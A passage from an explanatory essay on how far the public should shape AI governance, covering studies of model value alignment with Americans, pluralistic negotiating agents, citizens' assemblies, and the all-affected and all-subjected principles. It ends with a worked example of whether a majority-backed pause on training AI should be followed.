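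Companies have good reasons to keep the final decision, since a popular rule might conflict with the law or make a model dangerous. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects to how much control they keep. It finds that Claude's constitution explicitly leaves decisions to Anthropic, which ranks above both the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it. The essay also argues that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them, such as whether AI should pick bombing targets. But the document could also encourage debate, because critics can attack a published rule more easily than a secret one.

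These exercises also leave out the biggest decisions. A company that asks people how its chatbot should talk about politics does not learn whether they want the company to train a more capable model. Someone who wants AI development halted might spend an hour helping to improve the chatbot's behavior without being asked whether development should continue.

### Whose values the models fit worst

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, compared the values of 23 AI models with those of 1,649 American adults. They used ten situations, each involving a conflict between two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity). In one, a user with little in savings has had a bad day at work and wants help writing a letter to resign immediately. An AI that first walks the user through the alternatives prioritizes helpfulness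 over autonomy, while one that simply writes the letter does the opposite.

Everyone answered each question twice, with the options in reverse order. Mitic and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a person chose the same value both times. A person's weight for autonomy is the share of these choices that autonomy won. They measured the models' default behaviour in the same way, using 21 wordings of each situation. If *p₁* to *p₅* are a person's weights and *m₁* to *m₅* are a model's, then

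*fit = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p₅m₅*

*regret = the person's largest weight − the best fit that any model offers*

Someone who gives autonomy a weight of 0.4 would get a perfect fit of 0.4 from a hypothetical model that gave weight only to autonomy. If the best real model gave her a fit of 0.18, her regret would be the difference, 0.22.

| Value put first | People | Models (of 23) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
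| Safety | 32.6% | 9 | 0.106 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 | 0.137 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 | 0.201 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 | 0.126 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 | 0.175 |

People who put autonomy first were the worst served, and 60% of all participants gave autonomy more weight than any model did. Newer models were usually further from people who put autonomy first than older ones were. The weight given to autonomy fell between the oldest and newest model in five of the six families tested, with Grok the exception. The fall came mostly in situations where little was at stake, so it is hard to justify as a result of safety training. In these situations, DeepSeek's oldest model chose autonomy 18 times out of 27, and its newest did so once out of 35.

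The amount of regret is harder to interpret. Each value appears in only four of the ten situations, so a model that answered every question consistently couldn't give any value a weight above 0.4. The finding that no model gives any value more than half the weight therefore means little, and the study compares real models with an ideal that even a consistent model couldn't match. A person's profile also rests on ten choices at most, so one different answer could change which value comes first. The labels are debatable too, since many people would call writing the letter more helpful. But none of this explains why so many people chose autonomy where the models didn't.

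The trilemma in the title is that a company with only a few models can't both give each person the best available fit and serve every group equally well. If people could choose among three ideal models, one each for safety, honesty and autonomy, average regret would fall from 0.140 to 0.032, but it would rise from 0.175 to 0.215 for people who put equity first.

Users can also give a chatbot instructions, and one told to respect their choices might score quite differently. Mitic and colleagues tested default behavior because that is what most people get. No company has to publish such a comparison or respond to one, although testing a model costs a few dollars at most. Elections are also unlikely to help, because people's political identity was almost unrelated to which value they put first.

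### Agents that argue for people

Ruth could never attend discussions of every AI rule that affects her daughter. An AI stand-in would interview her and then argue on her behalf with other people's stand-ins. Researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*.

The researchers began with 1,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people and wrote policies for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The policies were probably broad enough to please almost anyone, since 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kind of action. To force disagreement, the researchers then made agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less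 data, and paying people for their data.

They measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. If *p₁* to *p₄* are the percentages the person wanted and *g₁* to *g₄* are the group's, then

*similarity = 100 − ½(|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)*

If Ruth wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 but the group chose 25 for each, the similarity would be 80.

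In 5,947 of these discussions, again with simulated people, agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. In a second experiment, which used only Google's models, the group's budget was 6.2 points closer to what a person wanted if that person had an agent in the discussion. Telling the agent to write about 100 words per message instead of 5 brought the budget about 3.4 points closer, more than half the effect of having an agent at all. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain an advantage over those who don't, much as companies with good lobbyists do.

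The final experiment involved 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant went through three processes in random order, on topics picked at random from a list of six, and then rated their satisfaction with each process.

| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
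| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in the discussion | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

The researchers report that agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the difference in perceived fairness. These figures come from

*share recovered = (agents − single AI) ÷ (direct discussion − single AI)*

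The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. The paper's results imply lower shares on its two other measures of satisfaction, 58% when people compared all three processes at the end and 40% for the ratings they gave during each process. People liked agents better than a single AI on every measure, but how close their satisfaction with agents came to their satisfaction with taking part in person depended on when they were asked.

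Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". Participants were evenly split between preferring an agent and preferring a discussion with other humans, which the experiment didn't include. Eighty percent were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the agents.

The researchers also asked how far people trusted agents to represent individuals, communities, organisations and worldviews, but they plot the answers without discussing them. The difference between individuals and groups matters because Ruth can read and correct what her agent wrote, while no single person can do that for an agent representing "parents" or "Catholics". Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *AI-Voyager* that model-generated perspectives cannot represent the communities they name.

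The budgets were imaginary, so nobody had to spend anything according to the results.

### A prediction is not consent

Even if an AI agent correctly predicts that Ruth would accept weaker testing of chatbots in return for better parental controls, she hasn't agreed to it. Similarly, a surgeon who is sure a patient would consent to an operation still has to ask, because the decision is the patient's.

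Ruth could solve part of this problem by appointing the agent herself, as she might appoint a lawyer. The agent would then have what Pitkin calls authorisation, which a model that guesses her views from survey data lacks. This would not answer the other objections that Lazar and Manuali raise in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024). People who delegate politics to an agent don't practise being citizens, and they lose the chance to change their minds by meeting people who disagree with them. And when software combines everyone's views in a way nobody can inspect, people on the losing side have little reason to accept the outcome, whereas anyone can understand how they lost a majority vote.

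The experiment with 746 Americans only partly addresses the worry about changing minds. People changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent represented them and 15.4 points when they took part themselves, a fairly small difference. But some of the change may have come from people answering the same question slightly differently the second time, and they didn't meet another human in either process.

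*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help people accept decisions they disagree with. The system interviewed people by voice about work-related policies such as the minimum wage, predicted their support for each proposal and let them correct the prediction. A display then let users hear recordings of others describing the experiences behind their views. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display trusted the process more and thought the decisions more legitimate.

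People felt better about the process without gaining any more influence over the result. This is encouraging for anyone who wants citizens to accept decisions they opposed, but it is also a little alarming, because a company or government could use such a system to make people content with decisions it had already made.

The best reply to these objections is that most people have no voice at present. Nearly half of Americans in Verasight's May poll felt they had no voice on AI. Without an agent, Ruth would probably have no part in a discussion of testing rules. Agents could also join discussions that involve company secrets, which ordinary people can't attend. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent voters badly and that agents might follow people's preferences more faithfully. They think the experiment is worth running, but want AI kept out of formal decisions.

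That seems the right limit for now. An agent that warns officials about an objection they hadn't considered is useful even if its prediction about Ruth is wrong, because the officials can check the objection. If they counted its output as her vote, a wrong prediction would take away her say without her knowing.

### Obliging someone to act

Governments have sometimes committed in advance to act on a citizens' assembly's recommendations. British Columbia's government promised to hold a referendum if its assembly recommended a new voting system. It held the referendum in 2005. About 58% of voters supported the assembly's proposed system, but it needed 60% to pass.

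No government has made a comparable promise in the cases described here. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Irish governments have held referendums after earlier assemblies, including the one on abortion, so this one could have real influence if it goes ahead. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent assembly in Britain. A permanent body could ask ministers what happened to the previous year's recommendations, which an assembly that disbands after four days can't do.

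Companies can also bind themselves to outside decisions, as Meta did when it agreed to follow the rulings of its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, on individual posts. Rose suggests that a "People's Constitutional AI Council" could similarly give the public some oversight of AI companies. If OpenAI promised to follow a mini-public's ruling on a disputed part of its Model Spec, the public would have more power than it got from the 2025 survey. OpenAI could still withdraw the promise or send the mini-public only trivial questions.

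Frazier and Reddie would use the government's buying power instead. Panels drawn by lot would judge hypothetical cases, such as a difficult legal dispute, and AI models would be tested on the same cases. Agencies would then give a significant preference to the model whose conclusions and reasoning came closest to the panel's. Politicians couldn't choose the panelists, though they could still influence the appointed commission that runs the lottery.

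Frazier and Reddie acknowledge the plan's obvious danger, which is that companies would train their models to agree with the public even where the public is mistaken. The panel's judgement wouldn't bind officials, who could still buy a different model, but they would at least have to explain ignoring it.

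## How much weight public preferences should have, and whose

An official who must explain ignoring a citizens' panel gives the public's judgement some weight, but not the final word. Many people think it deserves more, and most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Frontier AI imposes serious risks and changes on people who did not choose them.
2. People who bear such effects deserve a say in the decisions that cause them.
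3. Present channels give many of these people very little say.
4. Governments and companies should therefore widen the channels.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, which is that wider channels would do more good than harm.

### Risks that people did not choose

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the people who build AI are deciding how much risk is acceptable, without democratic deliberation. It quotes a proposed safety target of a 1 in 100 million chance of death per person per year, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone already faces from natural hazards. If a company's engineers think there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everybody in the next ten years, their estimate works out to about 1 in 1,000 per person per year, or 100,000 times the target.

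Governments have become more involved since that paper appeared in April 2025, but companies still write most of their own risk thresholds.

Many people have chosen AI in the sense that they choose to use it. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley notes that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. These users accept some risk to themselves, but they can't accept on a neighbour's behalf the risk that a later model helps someone build a weapon. Masley criticises many calls to make AI democratic, but shares the worry about huge risks "that citizens never signed up for".

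Cars and the internet also changed the lives of people who never chose them, and nobody held a worldwide vote on either. That AI does the same therefore isn't enough to justify giving people a special say over it. The case for a special say is strongest where the harm could be both enormous and permanent, so it applies much better to training a dangerous model than to adding a feature to a chatbot.

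### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

The claim that people deserve a say usually rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to systems that influence loans, university admissions and the political content people see. The political philosopher Robert Goodin is the principle's most influential recent defender. His 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* gives the example of a government's fishing quota, which binds only domestic fishermen but affects foreign ones too.

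Goodin found that the simplest version of the principle is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, so Congress would have to know the result of a vote on AI before it knew who could take part. Goodin avoided this by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. In practice, that would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

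Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest in the outcome will vote at random and make no difference. This is only roughly true. If *n* people vote at random, the gap between the two sides is typically about √*n* votes. Suppose a rule matters to 500 people, who all vote for it, while a million others vote at random. The gap among the random voters would typically be about 1,000 votes, so the rule would lose about 31% of the time.

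The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom a law binds. Goodin points out in the opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that states also claim authority over foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism. On his reading, the principle implies that those foreigners should have a vote too, at least on those laws.

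When applied to AI, the all-subjected principle has odd results even within one country. A law requiring outside tests binds developers but not Ruth, so applying the principle law by law would let OpenAI's directors vote on it but not her. Defenders can avoid this by giving a say to everyone who lives under the state's authority as a whole. That still doesn't cover a company's decision to train a model, which is not a law and binds nobody outside the company. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle works best as a part of the all-affected principle.

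*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (Warren 2024) defends a narrower version, in which people have a stronger claim to a say in a decision the more it affects their essential interests, meaning their chances to develop their abilities and govern their own lives. The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected that when several men want to marry a woman who loves someone else, her decision affects them all, but none of them should get a vote on it. Warren replies that letting them decide would override her own essential interests. By the same reasoning, Ruth's neighbours shouldn't be able to stop her from using a chatbot merely because they dislike it.

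A strictly proportional rule would be

*share of the say = a person's stake ÷ the total of everyone's stakes*

If people's influence over a decision were proportional to their stake in it, Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, would get about 4% of the say over the risk of human extinction, because everyone has roughly the same stake in avoiding it. People living near a data centre would get almost all the say over its noise. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* suggests that proportional influence fits democracy best if democracy's purpose is to add up people's interests. But nobody can measure stakes accurately, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

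Theorists also disagree about what having a "say" means. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, takes the principle to be about a right to take part, by voting or some other direct influence, and treats a right to have one's interests considered as something broader. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, accept weaker forms of influence, such as speaking at a council or making officials review how a decision affects outsiders. Their example comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries benefit and others suffer, but only Texans and other Americans can vote where he operates. The case closely resembles frontier AI. It is a good argument for hearing the countries that might suffer, but showing that their citizens should vote in Texas takes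 a further argument.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that people should have a say over AI whether or not it leads to better results. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who defines domination as some people being able to set the conditions of others' actions when those others have no similar power over them. By this standard, a company could dominate people even if it made good decisions for them. They also cite an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants thought the process was fairer when they could discuss and change the result, although 80% of groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have found out that the original division was good.

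### People abroad, children and future generations

The two principles have different implications for people who can't vote where frontier companies are based.

| Group | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle | What they have now |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in countries without frontier developers | Included | Mostly excluded, unless a law reaches abroad | Their own government's laws and diplomacy |
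| Children | Included | Included, since laws bind them | Their parents' votes |
| Future generations | Included | Included only if a law lasts long enough to bind them | Whatever living people do for them |

A translator in Manila might lose work to an American model. The Philippines can regulate how businesses there use the model, but it can't decide whether a company in San Francisco trains the next one. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The panel and dialogue can give the Philippines evidence and a place to object, but they can't bind AI companies, and they are little help to people whose own governments ignore their views.

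*Responsible AI Governance* (2024) responds to a UN report that said AI should be governed "inclusively, by and for the benefit of all". The response calls for people with direct experience of AI's effects to help form the rules, but its discussion of inclusion is largely about access to AI tools. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises Elizabeth Seger's distinction between four things that people call democratising AI: wider use, wider participation in development, wider benefits and shared governance. The translator could use every model for free and still have no influence over what companies build.

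Since a worldwide vote on everything is impossible, Goodin suggests that international law could compensate people for harm from decisions made elsewhere. This might work for the translator's lost income if a court could trace the loss to a particular company, but it can't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. People abroad therefore most need a say before decisions are made when those decisions carry the worst risks.

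Goodin thinks guardians can represent children reasonably well if they know what is good for the child and are willing to act on it. Ruth is willing, but she may not know what the chatbot tells her daughter. Her daughter may also want privacy that Ruth would give up for safety.

Future people can't vote now, and although they could repeal a bad AI law, they couldn't reverse an extinction. But if influence were strictly proportional to stakes, they could be numerous enough to outweigh everyone alive, and whoever claimed to speak for them would have enormous power with no constituents able to object. That representative could also argue for either faster or slower AI development, since slowing it might prevent a disaster but delay new medicines. Giving a representative the power to investigate and demand explanations seems safer than giving them a block of votes. Wales has a Future Generations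 Commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't overrule them.

### Do AI companies need their own democratic mandate?

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the claim that people have too little say over AI. Himmelreich argues that broad participation in decisions about AI would duplicate existing institutions and require time and money that the most disadvantaged people lack. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

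As Wielinga and Buijsman explain, Himmelreich thinks an activity needs democratic legitimation if, for example, it coerces people or has pervasive effects on their lives. Himmelreich denies that AI has such effects by itself. When a bank uses AI to refuse loans, the bank holds the power, and the law already governs banks. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, so there is no older institution to hold responsible. Frontier models fall somewhere in between, because a hospital is responsible for how it uses a model but did not decide that the model should exist.

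Noorman and Swierstra, in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, add that democratic control of AI from the outside can fail because AI influences democracy itself. For instance, a voter might ask a chatbot about a bill to regulate the chatbot's maker.

The philosopher Annette Zimmermann worries that citizens are handing control to unelected companies. But an example in Zimmermann's *How to really democratize AI* supports Himmelreich's remedy. Several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names, such as HessenData and VeRA, that obscure its origin. Elected governments are responsible for the police, so the obvious solution is to make government purchases more open rather than to hold a citizens' assembly inside Palantir.

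Himmelreich's objection is therefore strong against giving every AI company its own parliament, but much weaker against making it easier for citizens to influence Congress or a regulator, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. Relying on existing institutions also wouldn't help the translator in Manila, because the ones with authority over American companies aren't accountable to her.

### Ignorance, persuasion and majority rule

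A parent who can't explain how an AI model works can still judge how much risk to her child is acceptable, and an engineer has no special expertise in that. Opponents of more public influence often say that people know too little about AI, but Zimmermann argues that the public doesn't need to become expert if journalists and activists can explain the choices. People still need to get the facts roughly right, though. Someone who thinks a 0.1% risk is 50% may support a policy that she would reject if she knew the true figure.

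Campaigns can also change what people want. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that AI makes mass persuasion possible and accepts that AI-assisted discussion has so far worked only in carefully designed settings. Zimmermann replies that control by company boards is worse than imperfect democracy. Another option is for an elected legislature to delegate technical decisions to an independent regulator.

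A better reply is to give stable preferences more weight. Americans prefer caution across many question wordings, but their choice of regulator changes with the wording, so officials could treat the preference for caution as an instruction and the choice of regulator as advice. Legislatures could also require more than a simple majority for decisions that are hard to reverse, though such a rule favours whatever happens by default. A 60% threshold would let a 41% minority keep a dangerous project going if the vote is on stopping it, or block the project if the vote is on allowing it.

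Majorities can also treat minorities badly. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on every new building and Muslims never get a mosque. People who find AI useful could lose in the same way. Suppose 700 voters would each gain one unit of benefit from banning an AI tool and 300 would each lose five, perhaps because the tool helps them manage an illness. The ban would win 70% to 30%, although it would take away 1,500 units of benefit and add only 700. Constitutional rights can prevent the worst cases, and legislators can ask whether a majority wants protection from harm or just dislikes what other people do. Masley accepts democratic control over AI that endangers others, much as people accept it for nuclear weapons.

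Masley's most original complaint is that appeals to "democracy" can hide a preference for a particular outcome. Some opponents of data centres say nobody wants them, which ignores the many people who use chatbots. Masley also thinks that AI models would become much more conservative if Americans voted on their values, which might disappoint some people who want such a vote. Support for outside voices can also disappear quickly. Google once appointed an ethics board with nine independent members. In an interview that Masley quotes, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman recalls that the board collapsed within a week, after protests against one member, a conservative who had made hostile remarks about gay and transgender people.

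Companies also invoke democracy selectively. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, criticises them for doing so without working out how to govern AI collectively. It opens with a 1950s toy laboratory that contained uranium, a good example of wide access without adequate control.

This suggests asking supporters of public influence which results they would accept, though it doesn't show that public influence is a bad idea. For example, a campaigner who wants a citizens' assembly on slowing AI should be able to say in advance that she would respect a vote to speed it up.

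In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but concede that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

### Rival groups instead of consensus

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han question whether widening the channels for public input should mean more citizens' assemblies. They argue that democracy depends on lasting groups with rival interests, such as parties, unions and social movements. Their members learn to bargain because they expect to meet again, and losers accept defeat because they might win next time. A citizens' assembly can find a sensible compromise, but it then disbands, leaving no group to fight for that compromise.

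One of their examples is the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who disagreed with them about what was fair. It took them a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. In Minnesota, a coalition called ISAIAH brought together Muslim centres, churches, rural organisers and childcare providers. It helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a majority of one in the state Senate.

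This is a convincing account of how people get laws passed, and the campaigns against data centres fit it well. But an AI company could release several new models in the time it took to reach agreement on kidneys. Relying on organised groups also leaves out people who can't organise, including future generations and most people abroad. A mini-public could at least hear evidence about their interests, and organised groups could then press legislators to act on its findings.

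### A majority wants a pause

Suppose that 60% of Americans want to pause the training of more capable AI models, but a rival country says it will continue. Half of the experts agree with Osei, who thinks the main danger is anyone building such models. The other half agree with Lind, who thinks it would be worse if a less careful rival took the lead. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe that Osei and Lind would each estimate, using invented figures.

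| | Osei | Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries continue | 10% | 5% |
| Only the rival continues | 8% | 8% |
| Both countries pause | 2% | 2% |

If *q* is the chance that the rival changes its mind and follows an American pause, then

*risk with a pause = 2q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 6q per cent*

Osei would support a pause whatever the rival did, because the risk would always be below 10%. Lind would support it only if *q* were above 50%.

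A legislator who acts as a delegate would vote for the pause. If *q* is only 10%, the risk with a pause is 7.4%, so if Lind is right, the delegate has raised the risk from 5%. The delegate may also have misread what voters want, since someone who told a pollster she wanted a pause may have assumed that other countries would join. But the voters who asked for the pause would share the risk it brings.

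A trustee might believe Lind and vote against the pause. If Osei was right, the trustee would leave the risk at 10% when she could have cut it to 7.4%. She would also have overruled most of her constituents on how much danger they should face, and they could vote her out only if an election came before the catastrophe.

The trustee's case for overruling constituents is weak here. If she gives Osei and Lind equal credence, the average risk is 7.5% without a pause and 7.4% with one, so expert opinion hardly favours either choice. The remaining question is mostly one of values, such as how to weigh delayed medicines against a slightly lower risk, and her constituents are at least as qualified to answer it. Public preferences deserve the most weight in cases like this. She would have a much better reason to vote no if nearly all experts agreed with Lind.

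A mini-public of 100 people could question the two experts and find out what the 60% would want if the rival refused to stop. But the companies would keep training models while it met, and members might not be allowed to see the secret evidence about the rival. A group this small could also misrepresent the public by chance. If fully informed Americans would favour a pause by 60% to 40%, a random group of 100 would have about a 97% chance of producing a majority for it. If they would favour it by only 52% to 48%, the chance would be about 62%. The legislature would still have to decide whether to follow the group's advice.

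The group might recommend a pause that starts only when the rival agrees to stop and accept inspections. Osei and Lind would both prefer this to no pause, because it lowers the risk if the rival agrees and changes nothing if it refuses. But the rival could then veto what most Americans want. The translator in Manila would face the same risk of catastrophe as Osei and Lind but have no vote in either country.
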